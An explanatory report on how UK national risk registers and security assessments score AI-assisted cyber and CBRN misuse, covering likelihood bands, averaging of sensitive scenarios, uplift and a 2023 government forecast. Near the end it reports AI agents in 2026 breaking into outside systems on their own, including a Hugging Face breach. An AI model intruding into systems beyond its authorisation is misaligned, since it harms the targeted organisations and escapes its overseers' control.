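# How national risk registers and security assessments score AI-enabled misuse

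## How governments assess national risks and where AI-enabled misuse can enter

A national risk assessment is a government's list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with a judgement of how likely and how damaging each would be. Typical entries are floods, pandemics, power failures, terrorist attacks and war. Officials use the assessment to decide which emergencies to plan for, what to stockpile and which responders to train. The United Kingdom has two versions. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is classified and circulates within government and among local emergency planners. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, first issued in 2008. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

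Officials who write national risk registers and security assessments now have to consider AI-enabled misuse, meaning deliberate harm that people plan, prepare or carry out using an AI system. The gravest cases are cyber attacks on essential services and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Intent distinguishes misuse from other AI risks. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise separates misuse from malfunctions and systemic risks.

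### Planning for emergencies rather than predicting them

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes each of its scenarios as a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of a risk after highly unlikely variations are excluded. These scenarios are not forecasts. In the pandemic scenario in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, half the population falls ill, but officials say the true share could be higher or lower. The likelihood given for a scenario applies only to that severe version, not to milder events of the same kind.

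Officials pick scenarios that stand for a wider class of danger rather than trying to list every one. They then plan for the consequences that many scenarios share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of power. A hospital, for example, needs much the same number of spare beds whatever caused the casualties.

An older internal guide to the NSRA method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes the filter. A scenario had to count as a civil emergency in law or pose a serious threat to national security. There generally also had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the following year. Attacks could instead qualify through credible evidence that potential perpetrators had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable. An attack could therefore enter the assessment before anyone had estimated its probability.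 Scenarios that did not qualify went onto a list for later review, sometimes because a more likely risk had similar effects and sometimes because there was too little evidence to assess them. The government has since revised the method, though it said in the 2023 register that the fundamentals had stayed the same.

### Who makes the assessment, and what the public sees

Each risk has an owner, usually the government department that handles the subject day to day. The owner writes the scenario and judges its likelihood and impact. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review this assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The older guide listed a CBRN group and a cyber group among these panels.

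Since 2023 the public register has followed the structure and method of the classified assessment (the NSRA), but officials withhold some highly sensitive material. An attack that is missing from the 2026 register's 95 entries may therefore still be in the NSRA.

The timetable for assessing risks has also changed, which matters because AI develops quickly. The Cabinet Office (2024) described an earlier version of the exercise, the National Risk Assessment, as running every two years, with extra updates when significant information arrived. With the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), ministers announced a "dynamic" process in which departments can reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes.

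The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuing, long-term challenges that erode security, the economy or society, and they can make acute risks more likely or more severe. Climate change, for example, contributes to particular floods and heatwaves. The NSRA once included both kinds, and under the older guide, risk owners were supposed to describe a chronic risk as a rise or fall over a set period. The UK government later removed chronic risks from the NSRA and, in July 2025, published them separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks, including AI, but doesn't score their likelihood, because officials reasoned that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic problems with no clear start or end.

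### Likelihood and impact

Risk in these documents has two parts: the chance that something happens in a given period, and the harm it would do. Neither is enough alone. Take two invented events:

- Event A has a 10% chance of happening in the next two years and would kill 100 people: 0.10 × 100 = 10 expected deaths.
- Event B has a 0.1% chance and would kill 50,000 people: 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 expected deaths.

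"Expected loss" here means the average loss over many such two-year periods. Event B is a hundred times less likely than event A but has five times the expected loss, which is why governments spend money preparing for attacks that have never happened.

If the true chance of event B were 0.01% rather than 0.1%, its expected toll would drop to 5 and the order would reverse. There is usually no long record of catastrophic attacks to show which figure is right, so the evidence may not settle which event ranks higher. The UK register avoids some of this difficulty by not multiplying likelihood by impact. Officials place each scenario on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and users decide how to weigh the two. The register also counts much more than deaths as impact, which the government assesses across seven dimensions, including the economy, essential services and the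 environment.

### Four forms an assessment can take

Writers can state uncertainty as precise values, as ranges or as phrases, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out. Government documents mix these, and they add scores. Whether an assessment of AI-enabled misuse is quantitative depends on which of four forms it takes:

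- A qualitative judgement, such as "AI could make biological attacks easier". Two readers could agree with it while one has 1% in mind and the other 60%.
- A word tied to a percentage range, such as "highly unlikely" where an official table gives that phrase a value of roughly 10% to 20%.
- A score standing for a range. On the UK register's five-point scale, a future pandemic has a likelihood of 4, which means 5% to 25%.
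- A point estimate or a distribution. An analyst might give a 2% chance over two years, or a central figure of 2% with a 90% chance that the right answer lies between 0.3% and 8%.

A qualitative judgement sets no numerical bounds on a risk, even when the people making it have excellent information. A score such as "3 out of 5" is also a qualitative judgement if it has no published range behind it. Words and scores tied to published ranges are quantitative in a weak sense, because they set bounds. A reader can say that one risk is more likely than another if their ranges do not overlap, but can do only loose arithmetic with them. Subtracting one wide range from another leaves a range so wide that it may not show the direction of a change. Point estimates and distributions support ordinary calculation, but they can still be wrong.

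### The probability yardstick

The UK's main table matching probability words to numerical ranges comes from a team called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The current version is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UK Government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* traces PHIA's origin to the government's response to Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

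| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts write the word, and readers can use the table to see roughly what number it stands for. Analysts avoid a bare figure such as 55% because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure would look more exact than it is. PHIA also uses the yardstick to make analysts commit to a judgement rather than imply one with a sentence such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". US intelligence agencies have a similar yardstick.

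Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability of the event. The confidence rating reflects how well supported the judgement is, including the quality of the sources, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. An analyst could judge with low confidence that an AI-assisted attack is highly unlikely, which would warn a minister that the judgement might soon change.

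The yardstick is coarse at the low probabilities that matter most for catastrophic attacks. "Remote chance" covers anything from just above zero to about 5%. Event B above, at 0.1%, is a remote chance, and it would still be one at 4%, with forty times the expected deaths. The national register's scale is finer here, with three bands below 5%. The register also prints slightly different ranges beside PHIA's terms, giving "highly unlikely" as 5% to 25%, so percentages from the two tables may not match.

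### Three ways for AI to enter

A national assessment could include AI-enabled misuse as a separate scenario, such as "AI-assisted release of a pathogen", with its own likelihood and impact. It could instead change the score of an existing scenario because AI has made attackers more capable, or treat AI as a long-term trend outside the scored list. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior technology minister Narayan (2026) touched on the first two options when he warned that growing AI capabilities "may exacerbate existing risks and present new risks".

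The assessment method makes it hard to add a separate scenario for AI-enabled misuse. Under the older guide, the committee that considered new entries asked whether a scenario had consequences that no other risk captured, and whether it was significantly more likely than risks with similar consequences. A pathogen does the same damage whether or not its maker consulted a language model, so an AI scenario would have to involve a new kind of harm, or a markedly more likely one, to get its own entry. The 2026 additions fit this reading. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems (Defence Online, 2026), all of which officials named after the target rather than the attacker's tools. When an MP asked about a different AI danger, loss of control over AI systems, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the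 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk.

Changing an existing score is the more natural route. The older guide listed a change in an attacker's capability or intent as a reason to revise a risk, and the register still bases the likelihood of an attack on judgements of the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. AI could raise capability, and it could raise or lower vulnerability because defenders use it too. According to the 2026 guide, AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry, but the guide gives no figure for how far AI has moved any score.

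The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a full entry on AI as a long-term trend. It links AI to two acute risks, CBRN attack and cyber attack, and says that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "may be used to design bioweapons". It gives no probability for this and says it does not try to predict the future. However, chronic risks are formally considered in scoring acute ones, because at every update of the NSRA and the NRR, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. Outsiders cannot see how that evidence affects a score, because each published scenario has one likelihood and no separate line for AI.

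### Uplift, total risk and added risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A model that only repeats what someone could already find with a search engine and a good library provides little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. British officials rarely use the word in these documents. Their nearest phrase is that AI may lower the barrier of entry to new threat actors, which concerns how many people can attempt an attack. Uplift could also make skilled attackers' attacks more damaging, in which case it would affect impact as well as likelihood.

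AI developers test for uplift and define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. To estimate national risk from a measured uplift, assessors also need to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether AI helps with the step that was holding them back, and how often the authorities would stop them. Help that adds almost no risk when it goes to ten thousand curious people with no wish to hurt anyone could matter a great deal if it went to one determined group.

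Total risk is the risk of an attack by any means, with AI as it exists. Added risk is the difference between total risk and the risk in an otherwise similar world without AI. Suppose the total risk of a certain attack over two years is 3%, and would be 2% without AI. AI then adds one percentage point, a 50% increase. Suppose also that attackers would use AI in two thirds of the cases that make up the 3%. The chance of an attack involving AI is then 2%, twice the added risk, because some of those attackers would have succeeded anyway. Counting attacks involving AI therefore overstates what AI contributed, at least in this example. If AI also deterred other attackers or helped the police catch them, the added risk would be smaller still and could be negative.

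The likelihoods in a national register are totals that include any contribution from AI. If AI raised a likelihood from 2% to 3%, the score on the UK scale would stay the same, because both figures fall in the 1% to 5% band. An unchanged score is therefore compatible with a large proportional increase from AI, and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in a hostile state's intent.

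## How the UK National Risk Register scores attacks that AI could assist

Each attack's score on the UK register starts as an entry in a spreadsheet. Under the older guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (the Cabinet Office team that ran the exercise) settled the reasonable worst-case scenario and then sent the spreadsheet to the risk owner. For the 2023 edition, the UK Government set up expert groups. Some reviewed one type of risk, such as cyber or CBRN attack, while others compared one type of harm, such as disruption to essential services, across many scenarios. Part of the experts' job was to point out uncertainties, correct inconsistent impact scores and identify long-term trends behind a risk, so an expert who thought AI was changing a threat could have said so then.

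### Turning judgements into a likelihood score

Owners of non-malicious risks, such as floods and accidents, use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks, the period is two years because malicious threats can change much more quickly, as the UK Government explained in its 2026 guide.

Assessors combine their judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability into one percentage. Officials have described the process in the register only in general terms, without a formula, so the following arithmetic is an invented illustration. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group will attempt an attack in the next two years, a 20% chance that it could mount the attack, and a 40% chance that the target's defences would then fail:

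0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4%

If AI raised the capability figure from 20% to 30%, the total would be 6%. If defenders also used AI and reduced their chance of failure from 40% to 25%, the total would be 3.75%, slightly below the starting point. Someone who saw only the first and last totals could not tell that AI had affected the attack.

Officials then convert the percentage into a score. The bands have stayed the same in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 publications. The UK Government's 2025 register matches them to the PHIA yardstick as follows:

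| Score | Chance of at least one occurrence in the period | PHIA term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | above 25% | Unlikely, and every stronger term |

The register's likelihood labels can confuse readers because intelligence reports use different words for the same probabilities. In the 2026 guide, officials label a pandemic's 5% to 25% likelihood "High", and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a business continuity organisation, also describes a pandemic as highly likely. The PHIA term for the same band is "highly unlikely". A one-in-ten chance is low in everyday life but high for a national catastrophe, and officials explain that the top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the NSRA is a relatively low-likelihood event. The percentages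 are therefore a better basis than the labels for comparing the register with an intelligence report.

Each band starts at five times the percentage of the one below it. The government says that a risk scored 3 is approximately five times as likely as one scored 2, but that is only a rule of thumb. Two risks one score apart can be almost equally likely (0.99% and 1.01%) or differ by a factor of 23 (0.21% and 4.9%).

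Large changes in likelihood can also fall within a single band and leave the score unchanged. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 6% to 12% over two years, the score would stay at 4 and the attack would not move on the published grid. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths would have risen from 60 to 120. The likelihood would have to more than quadruple, to above 25%, before the score changed, whereas an attack that started at 4.9% would get a new score after rising by a fraction of a percentage point.

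The scale also doesn't reflect how many times an attack happens, because officials estimate the chance of *at least one* occurrence. A cyber attack that is certain to happen once in two years and one that is certain to happen twenty times would both score 5. This is a particular weakness for AI-enabled cyber attacks, because the government expects AI to make them faster and easier to launch, which could increase their number.

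Officials plot attacks and non-malicious risks on the same grid, although they assess the likelihood of attacks over two years and of non-malicious risks over five. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the same attack would have about a 10% chance over five years and score 4. The grid can therefore make attacks look less likely than natural hazards and accidents that happen just as often.

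Each likelihood and impact score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors such as global events. On each risk's page, officials show the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot on the chart. For example, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, officials put the likelihood of a widespread digital outage, a new risk in 2026, at from 1% to more than 25%. That range covers three of the five likelihood scores, and the estimated impact ran from moderate to catastrophic.

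### Impact scores and their upper limit

Assessors judge the harm from a scenario in seven areas:

- Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness, mental health and the need for evacuation or shelter.
- Behavioural impact covers changes in what people do, and public outrage.
- Essential services include health care, transport, education, food, water, energy, finance, telecommunications and government services.
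- Economic damage includes lost working hours.
- Environmental impact covers damage to the environment.
- Security covers the effects on police, armed forces, borders and the criminal justice system.
- International impact includes damage to the UK's foreign relations, breaches of international law and displacement of people.

They concentrate on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Each area gets a score from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The UK Government gives example cut-offs for three measures in its 2025 register:

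| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | more than 1,000 | more than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original. Officials used the same cut-offs in 2023. The consequences that Infosecurity Magazine reports for "moderate" attacks in the 2026 edition match the upper limits for a score of 3.

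In 2023 and 2025, officials wrote that they combine the seven scores into one overall impact score. The 2026 guide adds that the most severe consequences drive the result. Neither explanation includes a formula. An attack that killed nobody could score 3 overall by shutting down hospitals or banks, so a 3 doesn't mean that officials expect between 41 and 200 deaths.

The top band for deaths has no upper limit. An attack that killed 1,500 people would score 5, and so would one that killed 10 million. At a 2% likelihood, the first has 30 expected deaths and the second has 200,000. In the lower bands, each upper limit is about five times the previous one. If the scale continued that way, 10 million deaths would score 10. AI could make a biological attack already in the top band far more lethal without changing its score.

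An impact score can also change a lot because assessors have learned more about the consequences, even if nothing in the outside world has changed. In the 2025 register, the UK Government rated the impact of "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" as minor, the lowest level. It raised the rating to catastrophic, the highest level, in 2026 after further analysis suggested much more significant effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. If a future edition raises the score of an attack that AI could assist, readers will need the government's explanation to judge whether the change is evidence about AI.

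### Average scores for sensitive attacks

Most risks have their own position on the grid. For the most sensitive risks, officials group similar scenarios and publish only each group's average likelihood and impact scores. They say this lets them share information without exposing details that could harm national security or commercial interests. Many of the attacks that AI could assist fall into these groups. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* page for civil nuclear sites gives the average position for all "cyber attacks on infrastructure", so the public can't see how likely or damaging officials think an attack on a nuclear site would be.

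Suppose a group contains four secret scenarios, each with a likelihood score of 1. New evidence about AI then raises one of them to 2:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.25

The grid has only whole-number columns, so the published score stays at 1 if officials round to the nearest column. The public would then see no change, even though the chance of the affected attack could have risen ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%.

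The average is also a poor guide to the chance that at least one attack in the group will happen. In the same example, suppose three scenarios each have a 0.1% chance and one has a 0.9% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 1.2%, which would score 3 as a single risk. The published score for the group would still be 1, because the average describes a typical scenario rather than the combined risk of all four.

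In the 2025 edition, the combined likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. That score is an average, so readers can't tell whether one scenario became much less likely or several became slightly less likely.

### Cyber attacks and AI in the 2026 edition

The Cabinet Office's press release for the July 2026 edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, announced seven new risks and the removal of one, disruption to Russian gas supplies. These changes raised the total from 89 risks to 95. Three of the new risks are cyber attacks, and another is interference in democratic processes.

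Because AI is classed as a chronic risk, it has no scored entry of its own, but risk owners must take it into account. Officials say in the 2026 guide that they continue to monitor how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the register's risks.

Ministers and officials connected AI to the new entries in general terms. According to the press release, officials added the cyber attacks "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, said that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that he also told Parliament the updates were necessary because AI was spreading and critical infrastructure increasingly depended on computer systems. These statements help explain why officials wanted new scenarios, but they don't include estimates of how likely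 the attacks are or how much of that likelihood comes from AI. Neither the press release nor the guide attributes any score or change in a score to AI.

Infosecurity Magazine reports the following details for the three new attacks:

| Target | Scenario | Recovery | Likelihood over two years | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | A sophisticated attack on one or more shared data centres, with theft of data | Days to weeks for disaster recovery, possibly years to restore information | 5–25% | Moderate |
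| Water infrastructure | An attacker disrupts a water company's control systems | Several months | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Police systems | Damage to investigations and prosecutions, and less access to intelligence | Days for the worst effects, months for continuing disruption | 5–25% | Moderate |

The magazine adds that a moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. These figures are probably not estimates for each attack, because they are the general limits for a score of 3 and up to 200 deaths would be a surprising forecast for data theft.

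The three attacks also have identical scores, even though they are very different. The scores match the published average for "cyber attacks on infrastructure" in both 2023 and 2025, which was a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact. The new scenarios may have been added to that group and given its average. This would help explain why the impact of a cyber attack on a water company is rated moderate when that of a non-malicious water failure is now rated catastrophic in the register, although the two scenarios may also differ in scale. If the scores are averages, the public has no separate official estimate for any of the three attacks.

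Scores for cyber attacks changed little between the two earlier editions. In 2025, officials rewrote the scenarios for attacks on health and social care and on transport, but listed no change to either score. The average for cyber attacks on infrastructure stayed in the same place. The published scores therefore provide no evidence that AI made these attacks more likely between the two editions, although the underlying likelihood could have risen almost fivefold within the 5% to 25% band.

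### CBRN attacks since 2023

Officials describe their CBRN scenarios only in outline. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* page covers chemical releases in enclosed and open spaces, contamination of food or water, and biological attacks ranging from a small targeted incident to a widespread one with catastrophic effects. The register groups CBRN attacks by size:

| Group | Likelihood over two years, 2023 and 2025 | Impact, 2023 and 2025 |
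|---|---|---|
| Smaller scale | 5–25% | Limited |
| Medium scale | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Larger scale | 1–5% | Catastrophic |

This fits the general pattern of the 2023 register. The Record's news report *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* observed that the register's most damaging risks were not very likely.

The figure of 1% to 5% for larger-scale attacks is the closest thing in the register to a public British estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophic CBRN attack. Because it comes from an average of scores, some of the scenarios behind it may be less likely than 1% or more likely than 5%. It also combines different types of weapon, and the register has no separate score for a biological attack, although much of the concern about AI is about biology. If AI had made biological attacks more likely and other CBRN attacks had not changed, the average could easily have stayed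 the same. The register does have a separate score for an *accidental* release of a pathogen from a laboratory. In 2025 its likelihood was below 0.2% over five years, with limited impact.

None of the three groups moved between 2023 and 2025, and officials listed no CBRN changes in the 2025 edition. This comparison is of limited use because the government finalised the assessment behind the 2023 register in autumn 2022, around the time that OpenAI released ChatGPT. That assessment is unlikely to have included much evidence on how chatbots might help attackers. The 2025 edition followed two years of rapid progress in AI, but it was only the first wave of updates under the new dynamic process. Officials did not say whether they had reassessed the CBRN scenarios and kept the same scores or had not yet reached them.

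In the 2026 guide, the UK Government includes CBRN attacks among the country's most significant risks. It says that further evidence on impact and likelihood has strengthened several of the assessments for state and terrorist threats, but not which ones or whether their scores rose. The guide's grid numbers the CBRN groups 7, 8 and 9 but has no key to show which size of attack each number stands for. Officials reordered these numbers between earlier editions, moving larger-scale attacks from 9 in 2023 to 7 in 2025, so the position of a number on the 2026 grid can't establish that a CBRN score has changed.

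### Criticism of the short horizon and the single worst case

The Royal Academy of Engineering, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks and the Covid-19 Inquiry have examined how the government assesses national risks. Between them, they criticise the assessment for looking only a short way ahead and for relying too heavily on one worst case for each risk. Both criticisms apply directly to attacks that AI could assist.

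The academy took part in a review of the NSRA that the UK Government called the most substantial since the assessment began. The Lords inquiry also informed the review. Officials responded by assessing non-malicious risks over five years, saying they could do so with confidence, but kept the two-year period for attacks.

There is a reasonable case for the shorter period, because a five-year estimate for an AI-assisted attack would depend on the abilities of AI systems that nobody has built and the intentions of groups that may not yet exist. However, some preparations that officials base on the register, such as building medical stockpiles or training specialist responders, can take longer than two years. A threat that is small now but likely to grow quickly could therefore get a low score until little time is left to prepare.

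AI can also change a great deal in two years. Assessors could base the capability judgement on the AI systems that attackers can use now, or on those they are likely to have by the end of the period. The second approach could produce a much higher likelihood for the same attack. The register's account of its method doesn't specify which approach assessors should take.

Infrequent publication adds to the problem. If the two-year period for the 2023 scores began when officials finalised the assessment in autumn 2022, it ended in autumn 2024. The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), came out on 16 January 2025, and the one after that appeared 18 months later. Under the dynamic process, departments can now update the classified assessment as often as they need to, which works well for officials who can read it. Businesses, charities and researchers who rely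 on the public version still have to wait for the next edition.

The criticism of single worst-case scenarios became prominent after Covid-19. Before 2023, officials based the register's pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, Module 1, recommended that governments move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

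In 2023, the UK government replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario and expanded the impact assessment to measure its own ability to deliver services. In the 2025 register, it said it was revising its worst-case scenarios to include multiple, varied ones. Ministers also brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments.

Additional scenarios would help in assessing AI-enabled misuse because AI could affect some versions of an attack much more than others. It might help many unskilled people attempt small attacks while giving little help with a catastrophic one, or it might remove the last obstacle for a capable group. The three sizes of CBRN attack partly separate these possibilities. But officials publish an extra scenario only if it would have substantially different impacts or require significantly different planning, so the fact that AI had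 made an attack easier would not by itself justify adding one.

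## UK assessments of AI outside the scored register

The National Risk Register gives no figure for how much AI adds to the chance of an attack. The UK Government's other work on AI includes its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which describes AI as a chronic risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps its own register of AI risks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a team within the department, tests what the most capable models can do.

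### Why officials treat AI as a chronic risk

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science jointly developed the method for the chronic analysis. They explain that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". The national register's likelihoods apply to defined events, and many of AI's possible effects on society aren't events of that kind. If fake videos gradually make people trust the news less, or firms gradually hire fewer junior staff, the change has no clear start date to forecast and can't be counted as a single occurrence.

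An AI-assisted attack is a defined event. If a group released a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the release would have a date and officials could count the casualties. The register already gives the percentage likelihood of CBRN and cyber attacks over two years, although attackers' intentions are hard to judge whether or not they use AI. The official reason therefore applies to job losses and mistrust, but not to most misuse. When AI first appeared in the register in 2023, officials themselves described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute", Tech Monitor reported.

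Officials can also give probabilities for some slow, systemic risks. Climate change is on the chronic list too, and officials write that warming is "likely" to reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s unless emissions fall rapidly. Climate scientists can make that forecast because they have a defined outcome, long records and tested models. For AI-enabled misuse, assessors could define the outcome but have very little record to work from. That makes scoring harder, but the same is true of a cyber attack on a nuclear site, which officials do score.

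People outside the UK government have estimated the probability of at least one sudden AI event, losing control of an AI system. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary that uses the UK assessment as a benchmark, puts it at 10–20% in the next five years. Loss of control is not misuse, and there is no record of past cases to check the figure against. But the estimate is in the form the register needs, and would score 4 for likelihood on the UK's five-year scale for non-malicious risks, the same as a pandemic.

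A better argument for the chronic label is that AI contributes to attacks rather than being a type of attack. If officials scored "AI-assisted cyber attack" alongside "cyber attack on a water company", they would count some attacks twice. They avoid this by having risk owners include AI's effect in each attack's score, which is reasonable but leaves the public without a separate likelihood for AI-assisted attacks.

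### What the Chronic Risks Analysis says about misuse

Officials chose the 26 chronic risks after consulting experts inside and outside government. For each one they reviewed the literature, asked academics and other departments to challenge it, and used workshops and existing government scenarios to think about the future. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. This must have involved some judgement of relative likelihood, but officials published only diagrams of example links, which have captions such as "Terrorist may use bioweapons" and don't show which links are strongest.

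Four chapters deal most directly with AI and serious attacks. Each ends with a view of the future, divided into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties":

| Chapter | What AI could do for attackers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Easier access to models, particularly open-source ones, could empower less sophisticated attackers | Short term |
| Cyber security | AI or commercial hacking tools could let opportunistic attackers quickly become more capable | Short term |
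| Engineering biology | Attackers could try to get around safeguards and combine AI with engineering biology to make weapons | Short term |
| Terrorism | Easier access to AI could let terrorists adopt more sophisticated and technical methods | Longer term |

None of the four chapters has a likelihood or impact score. Nearly every statement about misuse uses "could" or "may", and officials don't say how many years "short term" covers. They place AI-assisted biological weapons in the short term but terrorists' move to more technical methods in the longer term. These timings could both be right if the biological weapons forecast concerns states or other capable groups, but officials don't explain the difference. It's also unclear whether they expect either development within the register's two-year period.

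Officials quote a National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. This is the nearest thing to a probability for AI misuse, but it describes a trend and does not give the likelihood of any particular attack.

The figures in the chapters mostly cover past events. Nine terrorist attacks in the UK between 2018 and 2023 killed six people and injured 20, and attackers have used blades or blunt weapons in almost 80% of attacks since 2018. According to the cyber chapter, 43% of businesses reported an attack within 12 months. Assessors could start from such figures when estimating likelihood, but officials don't count attacks involving AI separately.

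Some of the evidence was also old by the time of publication. In the terrorism chapter, officials say that terrorists could use AI to help design biological weapons, and cite the 2023 counter-terrorism strategy and a DSIT paper from the same year. In the AI chapter they mention AISI as a safeguard, but they cite none of its test results in any of the four chapters. The government plans a new edition before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029, when the AI chapter could be four years old.

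The analysis can be used without probabilities. Officials suggest that organisations pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which those risks combine, and trace the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years or more. In their example, criminals use AI-designed ransomware while firms can't find enough cyber security staff. Such an exercise can expose weaknesses in an organisation's plans, but it is less useful for deciding which of two scenarios deserves more money.

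### A government forecast from 2023

Two years before the chronic analysis, the government did attach probabilities to judgements about AI misuse. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. Its authors included a probability yardstick with the same ranges as the current PHIA table, and they limited their forecasts mainly to the period up to 2025. Four of their judgements bear on cyber and CBRN attacks:

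| Judgement made in 2023 | Probability on the yardstick | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will enable less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks previously beyond them | 95–100% | Unclear |
| The pace of AI development will slow by 2025 | 25–35% | It did not slow in AISI's cyber tests |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | 25–35% | Apparently did not happen by then |
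| Dependence on physical supply chains will still hinder terrorists who use AI for sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% | Probably correct |

The first judgement is hard to check because it doesn't specify which attacks, or how many attackers, would count. In July 2025, officials were still writing that AI "could" empower less sophisticated attackers, a weaker claim than the one from 2023.

There is better evidence on hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cyber tasks of graded difficulty, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks can require up to ten years of experience. Models still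 failed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, so they had not fully automated hacking.

But the forecast went out of date quickly, and anyone using "unlikely by 2025" as a guide to 2026 would have been badly prepared. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems on their own. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions that a combination of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations. These incidents don't prove that AI can carry out every kind of hack unaided, and the 2023 forecast didn't define "fully automate".

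On physical attacks, the paper listed several obstacles that AI would not remove, including obtaining components and equipment, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. It added that these obstacles had been falling and that generative AI could speed this up. CIR Magazine reported that AISI later found models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. That finding suggests the skills obstacle has weakened, but it doesn't show whether a terrorist could obtain the materials.

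A few outcomes aren't enough to judge whether the probabilities were accurate. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times out of ten, and the absence of fully automated hacking by 2025 would be unsurprising even if the true chance had been 50%. Testing the forecasters properly would require dozens of judgements with clear deadlines.

The paper also gives no probability for an actual CBRN attack, only a statement that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for such attacks, without a yardstick term. But it shows that officials could make time-limited, probabilistic judgements about AI, which weakens the case for leaving probabilities out of the 2025 analysis.

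### DSIT's unpublished AI risk register

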